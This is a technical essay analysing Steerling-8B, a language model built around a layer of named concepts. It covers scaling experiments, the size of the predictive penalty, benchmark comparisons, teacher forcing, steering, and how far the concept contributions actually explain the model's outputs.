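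The small vocabularies probably wouldn't be enough for open-ended generation. The news classifier chooses among four topics, so its table of logits has a rank of at most four, and even the largest image task has only 102 classes. A language model with a linear readout seems to need at least several hundred variables just to predict well. It also has no fixed task that would make most subjects irrelevant. If each of 300 subjects needed its own hundred concepts, the combined vocabulary would be about as large as Steerling-8B's. A model that only answers questions about tenancy law might need far fewer concepts, but this would have to be shown for generated text.

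Varying the number of concepts by position is more promising. After "Los", the next token is very often "Angeles", so a few concepts may be enough to explain it, whereas the first word of a new paragraph could depend on many. Steerling-8B allows up to 160 concepts in both cases.

Confidence would be a poor signal for when to stop adding concepts. After "My favourite fruit is", a good model should spread its probability over several fruits, so it would never reach 90% confidence and would use every concept available. A better rule might be to stop when further concepts barely change the probabilities. The order of the concepts would also have to change from one position to the next, since the most useful concepts for a recipe differ from those for a court ruling. Sorting the concepts by how active they are would solve this, but it requires scoring the whole vocabulary again.

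## What a large vocabulary does to predictive quality

Steerling-8B's concept layer takes only about 3% of the training computation, but it could also make the model predict worse. To measure this, researchers can train two models on the same data with the same amount of computation $C$, one with the concept layer and one without, and subtract their losses:

$$\Delta(C) = L_{\text{with concepts}}(C) - L_{\text{without}}(C).$$

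The loss is a negative log probability, measured in nats. A penalty $\Delta$ of 0.1 nats means that the model with concepts typically gives the correct token about 10% less probability.

The penalty is a fixed offset if $\Delta$ is the same at every budget, and a growing one if $\Delta$ rises with $C$. Even a fixed offset takes more computation to make up at larger budgets, because each further reduction in loss of the same size takes more computation than the last. The losses in the table are invented. They fall by 13% with every tenfold increase in computation, close to the rate Madsen and colleagues measured for ordinary left-to-right models.

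| Computation | Loss without concepts | Loss with a fixed offset of 0.1 | Computation used, relative to an ordinary model with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3.00 | 3.10 | 1.7 times |
| 10 units | 2.61 | 2.71 | 1.9 times |
| 100 units | 2.28 | 2.38 | 2.1 times |

So a penalty that looks small in nats can be worth about half the training budget.

Steerling-8B's design makes a small predictive penalty likely. The residual restores whatever the concepts leave out, so the output layer receives what it would in an ordinary model, and the concepts can't restrict what the finished model predicts. They can still interfere with training, because the concept loss pushes the hidden state to be useful for detecting concepts as well as predicting tokens, and the training procedure randomly drops some of the residual. A small penalty would show that this interference is mild, but not that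 a model can predict well from concepts alone.

### The scaling experiment

Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. The layer had the same 33,732 named concepts at every model size.

A developer can use a given compute budget to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Madsen and colleagues set four budgets per model family. At each budget, they trained models of four to six sizes, adjusting the amount of text so that each run came within 15% of the budget. The loss is high at both extremes, so they fitted a U-shaped curve (a parabola in the logarithm of model size) for each budget. The curve's lowest point gives the best model size and loss for that budget.

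They then fitted two power laws to the four lowest points of each family:

$$\text{best size} \propto C^{\,a}, \qquad \text{best loss} \propto C^{\,b}.$$

If $a$ is 0.528, the model should be $10^{0.528} = 3.4$ times as large when computation increases tenfold. If $b$ is −0.060, the same increase reduces the loss to $10^{-0.060} = 87\%$ of its former value.

| Family | Size exponent $a$ (90% interval) | Loss exponent $b$ (90% interval) |
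|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) |
| Diffusion | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.503 (0.442 to 0.598) | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) |

The size interval in the last row comes from an earlier version of the paper by Madsen and colleagues.

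### Whether the penalty is a small, fixed offset

Guide Labs first described interpretability as a "fixed tax" in December 2025. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) compared models with and without concepts at three sizes per family and found that their learning curves almost overlapped. Madsen and colleagues conclude from the larger experiment that the concept layer causes a small, fixed offset for each type of model. They report exponents but not the offset's size in nats.

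The loss exponents don't fit a fixed offset very well. In both pairs, the exponent is further from zero with concepts, and the intervals don't overlap. Adding a constant to every loss should instead bring the exponent slightly closer to zero, because the same improvement is then a smaller share of a larger loss. At a loss of about 3, the fits imply that each tenfold increase in computation shrinks the penalty by 0.07 nats for left-to-right models and 0.13 for diffusion models. If this continued, the models with concepts would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

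Madsen and colleagues attribute the concept models' steeper improvement with size to the fixed vocabulary, which burdens small models most. Under their formula for training compute, the concept layer adds 31% to the compute per token in a model with 200 million parameters, 10% at 1.5 billion and 3% at 8 billion. At a fixed compute budget, the smallest model trains on about a quarter less text than its ordinary counterpart. This explains only part of the trend, since at a loss of 3 the extra 31% accounts for about 0.05 nats and the extra 10% for about 0.02. Small models may also have too little capacity to both detect tens of thousands of concepts and predict text well. In either case, the penalty shrinks because the vocabulary stays the same size while the model grows, so a developer who enlarges both shouldn't expect the same improvement.

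The size exponents are harder to interpret. Adding concepts raises the exponent from 0.528 to 0.621 for left-to-right models and lowers it from 0.632 to 0.503 for diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues call both shifts small. However, the budget for Steerling-8B is about 250 times the largest in the experiment, and over that range the shifts would make the best left-to-right model 1.7 times as large and the best diffusion model half as large.

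The direction of these shifts may not be real. Madsen and colleagues also used a separate fit to estimate how the best amount of text grows with computation. Computation is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of text, so the exponents for best model size and best amount of text should add up to about 1.

| Family | Size exponent, from the U-shaped curves | Text exponent, from the separate fit | Sum |
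|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.528 | 0.445 | 0.97 |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 0.621 | 0.524 | 1.15 |
| Diffusion | 0.632 | 0.481 | 1.11 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.503 | 0.374 | 0.88 |

The sums differ from 1 by about as much as the concept layer appears to shift the exponents. Subtracting the text exponents from 1 gives another set of estimates for the size exponents, and with those estimates, both shifts reverse direction. The paper is also inconsistent about the last size exponent, which an appendix gives as 0.686 in the text and 0.503 in the table. The size exponent has little effect on the penalty, because the U-shaped curves are fairly flat at the bottom and a model that is somewhat too large or too small predicts only slightly worse.

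A more serious limitation is that the two kinds of model overlap over only about a tenfold range of computation. The ordinary models stop at $10^{20}$ FLOPs and the models with concepts start at $10^{19}$, although Madsen and colleagues describe the experiment as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, 760 times the most used for any ordinary model in the comparison.

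### Predicting the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model

To predict Steerling-8B's loss from the small models, Madsen and colleagues used a formula with a floor:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $L_\infty$ is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The formula predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. A simple power law without a floor predicted about 2.25, so including the floor made the prediction more accurate.

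The remaining miss of 0.11 nats is small for an extrapolation this long. Under the fitted loss exponent, it is equivalent to about a 1.8-fold difference in computation, or more if the loss falls more slowly near its floor. The miss may have little to do with concepts, because the training setups also differed. The small models trained only on web text with an even spread of masking levels, while Steerling-8B trained on a broader mixture of data and used a different masking schedule for most of its training.

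The prediction shows that developers can use small models with concepts to plan a large one. It doesn't show how large the penalty is, because both the predicted and the actual loss come from models with concepts. The fitted floors don't show it either, because the small models barely constrain the floor for diffusion models with concepts, whose 90% interval runs from 0.14 to 2.47. The fitted floors are about 0.7 nats lower with concepts than without, but that interval is too wide to conclude that concepts would greatly improve a model with unlimited resources.

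The most direct test would compare Steerling-8B with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data in the same way, but without the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues report no such model. Its main training run would take about 156,000 A100 GPU-hours, or roughly $230,000 at $1.50 an hour. A cheaper test would train two smaller models, one with the concept layer and one without, at $10^{21}$ FLOPs each. Together they would take less than 3% of Steerling-8B's computation and extend the range of the comparison tenfold.

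### Removing the residual

Madsen and colleagues tested whether about 135,000 concepts capture everything a model needs for prediction. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one with the residual and one that predicted from the named and unnamed parts alone. If the concepts were sufficient, removing the residual would not make predictions worse.

The model without a residual had a higher loss from the first tokens and never caught up. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible of four endings to a passage, it levelled off at about 31% correct, compared with 36% for the other model. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated almost half of the improvement over guessing. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual in Steerling-8B because of this result and because they didn't know how the damage would change at a larger scale.

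The concept layer in this experiment was clearly incomplete, but the number of concepts may not be the reason. The unnamed concepts share 256 basic directions, while the model's hidden state has 2,304 dimensions. The named concepts have enough directions to fill the whole space, but the concept loss keeps each named concept near zero unless its subject is present. Most of what the model needs to choose the next word, such as grammar and exact wording, therefore has to pass through the 256 shared directions. In earlier experiments with narrow output layers, predictions got noticeably worse below about 1,000 dimensions. The obvious next test is to remove the residual from a model with uncompressed unnamed concepts, but Madsen and colleagues don't report doing this.

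Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo's December 2025 results suggest that this might work. Their layer has no residual and no compression, yet in both families they found only a modest, roughly constant penalty in validation loss and benchmark error. They compared these models with ordinary ones, not with versions that had a residual, so this isn't a direct test of the residual.

The training method may also have disadvantaged the model without a residual. At least half the time, training replaces the unnamed part's output with the exact difference between the hidden state and the correct named part. This replacement protects the output layer from the unnamed part's early mistakes, but in a model without a residual, it also gives the output layer information during training that the layer won't have afterwards.

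Removing the residual from a finished model seems to do less damage. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the post announcing the model, reports "only a small effect" on several benchmarks. Training had prepared the model for this by randomly dropping part of the residual. The residual may also matter more for learning than for the finished model's predictions, because it gives the error signal a direct path back to the layers below. Godey and Artzi found that narrow output layers lose most of that signal. However, the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, and a model can still choose the best of four answers when its probabilities for individual words have become much worse. The effect on the loss could therefore be larger.

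### The full training run and its benchmarks

Steerling-8B's main training run processed 1.2 trillion tokens in 21 days on 320 A100 chips (161,000 chip-hours), at about 37% of the chips' theoretical maximum speed. This is a normal rate for training a language model, so the concept layer doesn't seem to have slowed the hardware much. A second stage, called mid-training, added 150 billion tokens, which would have taken another 20,000 chip-hours at the same speed.

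Madsen and colleagues compare the result with six open models of similar size, which they say used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The average covers seven benchmarks, including the three shown. MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
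| LLaMA 2 7B | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The six other models average 57.8, and Steerling-8B scores about 6 points, or 11%, lower. Madsen and colleagues describe this as within approximately 10%. The gap to OLMo 2 is nearly 16 points. Differences in testing may explain part of that gap, because most of the other models' scores come from their own developers' reports.

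Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Without it, Steerling-8B averages 52.9, compared with 54.0 for LLaMA 2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. Steerling-8B's mid-training included about 16 billion tokens of maths text, so the lead probably reflects the choice of data more than the efficiency of the design.

LLaDA is the closest available match for Steerling-8B, because it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters but has no concept layer. The two score about the same on HellaSwag, and both score below the left-to-right models, so Steerling-8B's low score may be due to diffusion rather than concepts. LLaDA scores much higher on exam questions and maths, but it was also trained with more computation and on different data.

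Steerling-8B falls further behind after training to follow instructions. It averages 33.6 on a different set of six benchmarks, while the five models it is compared with average 45.4. All of these models date from 2023 to early 2025, so neither comparison shows how a concept layer would affect a current model.

### Separating the concept layer from data and masking

Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses have known causes other than the concept layer. The share of text blanked out during its main training run typically rose from 20% to 80%. The MMLU score peaked around the middle of the run, then fell by about a quarter to 29.8% by the end, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Maths and code also made up less than a tenth of the training text, at just over 100 billion tokens.

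Madsen and colleagues then trained several copies of the model on 10 billion further tokens each, varying the data and the masking.

| Further training | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 14.0 | 32.1 |
| Mixed data with some code, even masking | 41.6 | 32.8 | 37.6 |
| Mixed data with some code, heavy masking | 28.0 | 35.5 | 35.9 |
| Half maths, even masking | 37.6 | 44.1 | 37.9 |
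| Only code, even masking | 30.3 | 8.6 | 30.1 |

The average here includes two programming tests, so it isn't comparable with the one in the previous table. Changing only the masking changed the MMLU score by almost 14 points, although heavy masking was slightly better for maths. Changing only the data moved GSM8K from 8.6% to 44.1%. Every version had the concept layer, so it can't explain these differences. Madsen and colleagues had tested the increasing masking on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and seen no harm, which is a reason for caution about the other design choices they tested only at that size.

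Training a model to respond when a user raises a concept also appears harmless. Madsen and colleagues repeated the maths-heavy run with extra phases of this training, and scores on five benchmarks changed by less than two points, some up and some down.

After the full mid-training, Steerling-8B scored 46.4% on MMLU, still about 19 points below LLaMA 3 and LLaDA. Less computation, weaker data, the effects of the earlier masking and the concept layer could all contribute to the remaining gap, but without a twin model for comparison, nobody can say how much each matters. The scaling experiment makes it unlikely that the concept layer accounts for most of the gap, but that experiment measured loss in much smaller models, not exam scores.

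### When predicting concepts helps

Results from other models with concepts are mixed. Among the protein models, the one with 150 million parameters had a higher perplexity than its ordinary counterpart, equivalent to a penalty of about 0.07 nats, while the smallest did better than its counterpart. Other researchers trained both ordinary models, so differences other than the concepts may have affected the results.

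Learning concepts could even improve predictions, because it gives the model something to learn besides the next token. CoCoMix, a method from Meta described in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025), is based on this idea. An existing language model reads the training text, and a sparse autoencoder splits its hidden states into concepts. The new model learns to predict a selection of these concepts as well as the next token, and mixes its predicted concepts into its own hidden state. The paper reports that the new model needs less training text to reach the same quality.

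CoCoMix passes the rest of the hidden state through the network alongside its concepts, so the concepts aren't a bottleneck, and they are also unnamed. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can route its predictions through named concepts without losing predictive quality. It does make it more plausible that concept labels improve Steerling-8B's hidden state as well as constraining it, which would offset some of the drop in quality.

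Training on less text also doesn't necessarily save computation, because the existing model has to read the text to extract the concepts. Reading a token takes about a third as much computation per parameter as training on it. If the existing model is a tenth of the new model's size, extraction adds about 3% to the training computation, which a small reduction in text would offset. If the two models are the same size, extraction adds about a third, and the new model would need at least a quarter less text to use no more computation overall.

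## Whether the named concepts carry and steer the output

A model can predict well and still make little use of its named concepts. A concept is worth labelling and computing only if it is active in the right passages, contributes to the output, and has an effect that matches its name. A "football" concept would fail if it were active in recipes, barely changed any logit, or raised the logit for "the" instead of "goal".

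Madsen and colleagues have a measure for each of these requirements. Their models all share one vocabulary, so the results can't show whether 3,000 named concepts would have worked better.

### Detection, contribution and alignment

The concept loss measures detection. On text held back from training, Steerling-8B's is 0.002, averaged over all named concepts. This looks almost perfect, but nearly every correct answer is "absent". A chunk has about eight labels, so a typical concept is present in a share $p$ of about one chunk in 4,000. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept this probability would have a loss of

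$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)\approx 0.0023.$$

After rounding, Steerling-8B's loss is hardly distinguishable from that. The reference labels also come from the annotator model, not from people.

Guide Labs gives a more informative figure in its release post, an area under the curve (AUC) of 96.2%. This is the chance that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it, so guessing would give 50%. The scores clearly contain information about the labels, but for rare concepts even a good AUC allows many false alarms. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of the passages with a concept and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If one passage in 4,000 contains the concept, there are more than 200 false alarms per correct detection.

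Concept contribution, the combined share of named and unnamed concepts in the logits, measures how much the concepts affect the output. Steerling-8B scores 0.876. Madsen and colleagues don't report the share of the named concepts alone, and it can't be worked out from the combined score, which would be the same if named concepts contributed 5% and unnamed ones 82.6%. Training can also raise the score without the named concepts contributing more, because one of the losses trains the unnamed part to reproduce whatever the correct named part leaves out of the hidden state.

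The score can also be misleading when contributions cancel. If the named part adds 10 to a logit, the unnamed part subtracts 9, and the residual adds 1, the score is 95%. But the final logit is 2, and half of it comes from the residual.

A better test would set the named part to zero, hold everything else fixed, including the residual, and measure how much the predictions worsen. Recomputing the residual would restore what the test removed.

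Alignment measures whether a concept promotes words that fit its name. For a random sample of concepts, Madsen and colleagues list the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most. Mistral, which also named the concepts, then rates from 1 to 5 how well these tokens match the name and description. Steerling-8B averages 3.77. A 4 means most tokens fit, and a 3 means some fit but many are off-topic.

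This is decent evidence that a typical concept pushes the output roughly where its name suggests, but it doesn't show that the concept is active in the right passages. For example, a "planetary moons" concept could promote "orbit" and "Titan" but be active in passages about weddings. Alignment also works poorly for some concepts, such as a "matter-of-fact" tone, because few words are specific to them.

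In the smaller models, all the measures improved with training computation, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that models become easier to understand as they grow. Steerling-8B fell slightly short of the trend. Its contribution was 0.876 against a predicted 0.915, and its alignment was 3.77 against a predicted 3.87. More training text mainly improved alignment, while increasing model size mainly improved the concept loss, so no single split of a compute budget is best for both. Ismail and colleagues had earlier found that the AUC for detecting concepts stayed flat across model sizes.

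### Feeding true labels to the output layer

The model's concept scores are unreliable early in training, and relying on them would also encourage leakage. Madsen and colleagues therefore used teacher forcing, which replaces the model's named scores with the true labels before the output layer computes its logits. If a chunk's only label is "football", the named part becomes the full "football" direction, whatever the model's score for that concept. They did this every time at first, then gradually reduced it to half the time by the middle of the main run and kept it there.

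The researchers trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models to test whether the labels were still needed after the early phase. One kept teacher forcing at 50%, and the other reduced it to zero. The models predicted text equally well, but alignment reached about 3.7 in the first and stalled near 2.6 in the second.

Teacher forcing probably helps because it applies each direction only in passages labelled with its concept, so the direction learns to promote the words found there. This makes labels harder to do without, because the method uses them throughout the main training run, whereas a small labelled sample might be enough to define a concept.

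During mid-training, Madsen and colleagues reduced teacher forcing from 50% to zero, because a model in use has no true labels. Alignment did not fall this time. The labels seem to matter most while the directions are forming, although mid-training also included exercises that rewarded words that fit.

### Separating named and unnamed concepts

The independence loss discourages the unnamed part from duplicating the named part. It checks whether the two vary together across tokens:

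$$\frac{1}{d^2(M-1)}\sum_{a,b}\Big(\sum_t \tilde k_{t,a}\,\tilde u_{t,b}\Big)^2.$$

Here $\tilde k_{t,a}$ is entry $a$ of the named part at token $t$, minus its average over all $M$ tokens, and $\tilde u_{t,b}$ is the same for entry $b$ of the unnamed part. The hidden state has length $d$.

The independence loss detects a copied smile that the orthogonality loss used in image generators missed. In that example, the named list was (1, 0) with a smile and (−1, 0) without, and the unnamed list was (0, 1) with a smile and (0, −1) without. With one example of each, the products of the first named entry and the second unnamed entry sum to $1 \times 1 + (-1) \times (-1) = 2$, and all other sums are zero, so the loss is $2^2 / (2^2 \times 1) = 1$. The independence loss still misses copies that no linear method can detect, such as the two-variable code for "goal", "referee", "shares" and "profit".

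In Steerling-8B's main training run, this loss stayed near zero for the first two thirds, then rose to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to two changes that coincided with it. Training was blanking out most of each text, which left little context, and the output layer was relying more on predicted concepts. They infer this from the timing and did not repeat the run with only one of the changes.

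Some of the rise in the loss may come from growth in the two parts rather than more overlap between them, since doubling the size of both multiplies the loss by 16. Concept contribution also rose over the same period, which is consistent with this explanation.

For mid-training, the researchers added a second term that keeps the residual independent of the named part as well. The loss fell from 1.91 at the end of the main run to 1.55, but rose to 2.86 after training to follow instructions. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts in replies may differ from those in users' requests, which would make them harder to predict. Whatever the cause, someone who switches off a named concept in the instruction-following version has more reason to suspect that a copy remains.

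### Steering compared with prompting

To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, the software adds the concept's direction to the hidden state at every blank position, in a chosen layer and every later one. It adjusts the strength for each concept so that the largest direct effect on any token's logit is the same for every concept. Researchers steer ordinary models in much the same way but have to estimate the directions after training, whereas Steerling-8B already has a direction for each concept.

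*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Mistral rated each text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for its quality. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371. The test did not compare steering with asking for the concept in the prompt.

Madsen and colleagues added that comparison. They used 72 random concepts and had the model continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. In the prompting condition, they put the concept's name and description before the prompt. The harmonic mean in the last column is low if either score is low, so a method can't score well by repeating one relevant word.

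| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after the main run | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting, after the main run | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after the main run | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was much worse. Mid-training raised steering's combined score almost to the level of prompting. However, the prompting result is from the model before mid-training, which may also have improved the model's response to prompts.

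The average also hides uneven results across texts. Taking the harmonic mean for each text and then averaging gives only 0.963 after mid-training, because some texts were fluent but off topic and others on topic but clumsy.

Before mid-training, about a third of the tested concepts stayed inactive, with variables near zero, no matter how strongly steering added their own directions. These were mostly less frequent concepts, the kind that a large vocabulary is meant to cover. If the same share held for the whole vocabulary, around 11,000 named concepts would be unresponsive.

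These scores cover only adding a concept. Removing one is harder, because a direction that raises the logits of some tokens lowers those of others, and subtracting it reverses both effects. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They instead lower the logits of only the tokens that the concept promotes. If a concept adds 2 to the logit of "publisher" and subtracts 1 from that of "problem", plain subtraction changes them by −2 and +1, while the corrected version changes them by −2 and 0.

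### The cost of token-level labels

Madsen and colleagues attribute the weak steering to the model never having seen an added concept direction during training. Teaching it to respond to one required new labels, because a chunk label doesn't identify which words express the concept. They prepared a dataset of about 400 million tokens, each with its own concept labels.

During these exercises, training adds a concept's direction at the positions labelled with that concept and uses two extra losses. The first falls as the concept's variable becomes more active, and the second falls as the model gives more total probability to words that are unusually common in passages about the concept. If the activation is 0.5 and those words have a total probability of 0.2, the losses are $-\ln(0.5) = 0.69$ and $-\ln(0.2) = 1.61$. Training also keeps the ordinary generation loss so that the text stays fluent.

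Labelling this dataset by hand at one second per token would take one person about 56 years. A model with 24 billion parameters could read it using about $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, or 0.03% of Steerling-8B's training computation, though writing out labels for each token could take several times as many. Steerling-8B trained on the dataset four times, which added about 0.1% to its training tokens. The main difficulty is therefore getting accurate labels, and Madsen and colleagues report no accuracy check for the token-level labels.

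A shorter experiment separates the effect of these exercises from that of further training. Over 10 billion tokens of maths-heavy training, the combined steering score rose from 1.020 to 1.088 without the steering exercises and to 1.189 with them, so ordinary training on new data accounts for part of the improvement. Most of the difference between the two results came from better text quality.

The full mid-training run ended with a lower score of 1.148. It used different data, and about 150 billion tokens of ordinary training followed the exercises, so some of the benefit may have faded. Madsen and colleagues report that after the exercises the model activates a concept as soon as they add its direction, but they don't say how many of the previously unresponsive concepts now respond.

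### Whether training on the labels undermines them

A general objection to this approach is that it trains the model on the same signal that people later use to inspect it. The concept loss rewards scores that match the labels. A model could produce matching scores by recognising that a passage is about medicine and activating "medicine", while choosing the recommended drug for reasons that no named concept represents. Rewarding matching scores more heavily therefore makes them weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

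Several results raise a serious concern that named concepts may not carry or steer the output. CB-LLM's concept variables were accurate, but steering with them mostly failed on DBpedia until the researchers added adversarial training. In the teacher-forcing experiment, a model predicted equally well whether or not its concepts matched their names.

Steerling-8B's concept scores are part of the calculation that produces its output, so an engineer can calculate exactly how removing one concept's contribution changes a logit. An explanation that the model writes in words isn't guaranteed to be connected to its output in this way.

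This proves something only about the last step, and even there the residual leaves a lot of freedom in how the logit is divided among contributions. In the "goal" example, suppose training had made the "football" direction half as long. Its contribution would be 1.8 instead of 3.6, the residual's would rise from 1.0 to 2.8, and the logit would still be 7.0. The same hidden state and output can therefore have different explanations. Randomly dropping part of the residual during training limits this freedom but doesn't remove it.

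The exact prediction also applies only to a single run of the network. Steerling-8B fills in a block of text over many runs, and changing one token alters the hidden states in every later run. An engineer can calculate how removing the concept "football" changes the next logit, but has to generate the text to see how it changes a paragraph.

The sum doesn't explain how earlier layers set the concept scores either. "Veterinary medicine" might be active because the prompt mentions paws, or because earlier layers had already selected a veterinary drug. In the second case, the active concept is a result of that selection rather than its cause. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't make the whole model understandable.

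Ismail and colleagues use integrated gradients to trace a concept score back to the words in the prompt. For each word, the method moves in small steps from the model's representation of a blank to its representation of the word, and adds up how strongly the concept score responds. The blank is a reasonable starting point because the model's training inputs included blanks throughout. If "paws" gets a high value for "veterinary medicine", an engineer has a useful clue about where the confusion began. The method doesn't show how the layers between the word and the concept score processed the word.

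### What a person can inspect

Even with top-k selection, each logit has 160 contributions. Reading them all at five seconds each would take about 13 minutes per token, and four out of five would come from unnamed concepts. In practice, people will read a short list of the largest contributions. That list explains more of the logit if a few concepts dominate than if many small contributions add up, and Madsen and colleagues don't report which is the case.

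Summing each concept's contributions over a chunk leaves less to read but can hide important contributions. A concept that adds 3 to one chosen token's logit and subtracts 3 from another's has a total of zero, so it disappears from the ranking.

A concept may add a lot to a word's logit and still explain little about why the model chose that word. Probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so a concept that adds 3.6 to "goal" and 3.5 to "match" hardly affects the choice between them. To find out why the model preferred "goal" to "match", a reader can subtract each concept's contribution to "match" from its contribution to "goal" and rank the differences. These are easy to compute because the output layer is linear.

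Nobody seems to have published a study of whether people can do anything useful with these contributions. The human study of the vocabulary tested only the concepts' names. Guide Labs has an online game in which players match five concepts to the words they promote, but players don't have to explain an output. A better study would give engineers faulty answers with known causes, such as a dose taken from veterinary medicine, and show the concept contributions to only half of the engineers. If that half didn't find the causes more often or faster, the additional labels would be hard to justify as a tool for investigating errors.
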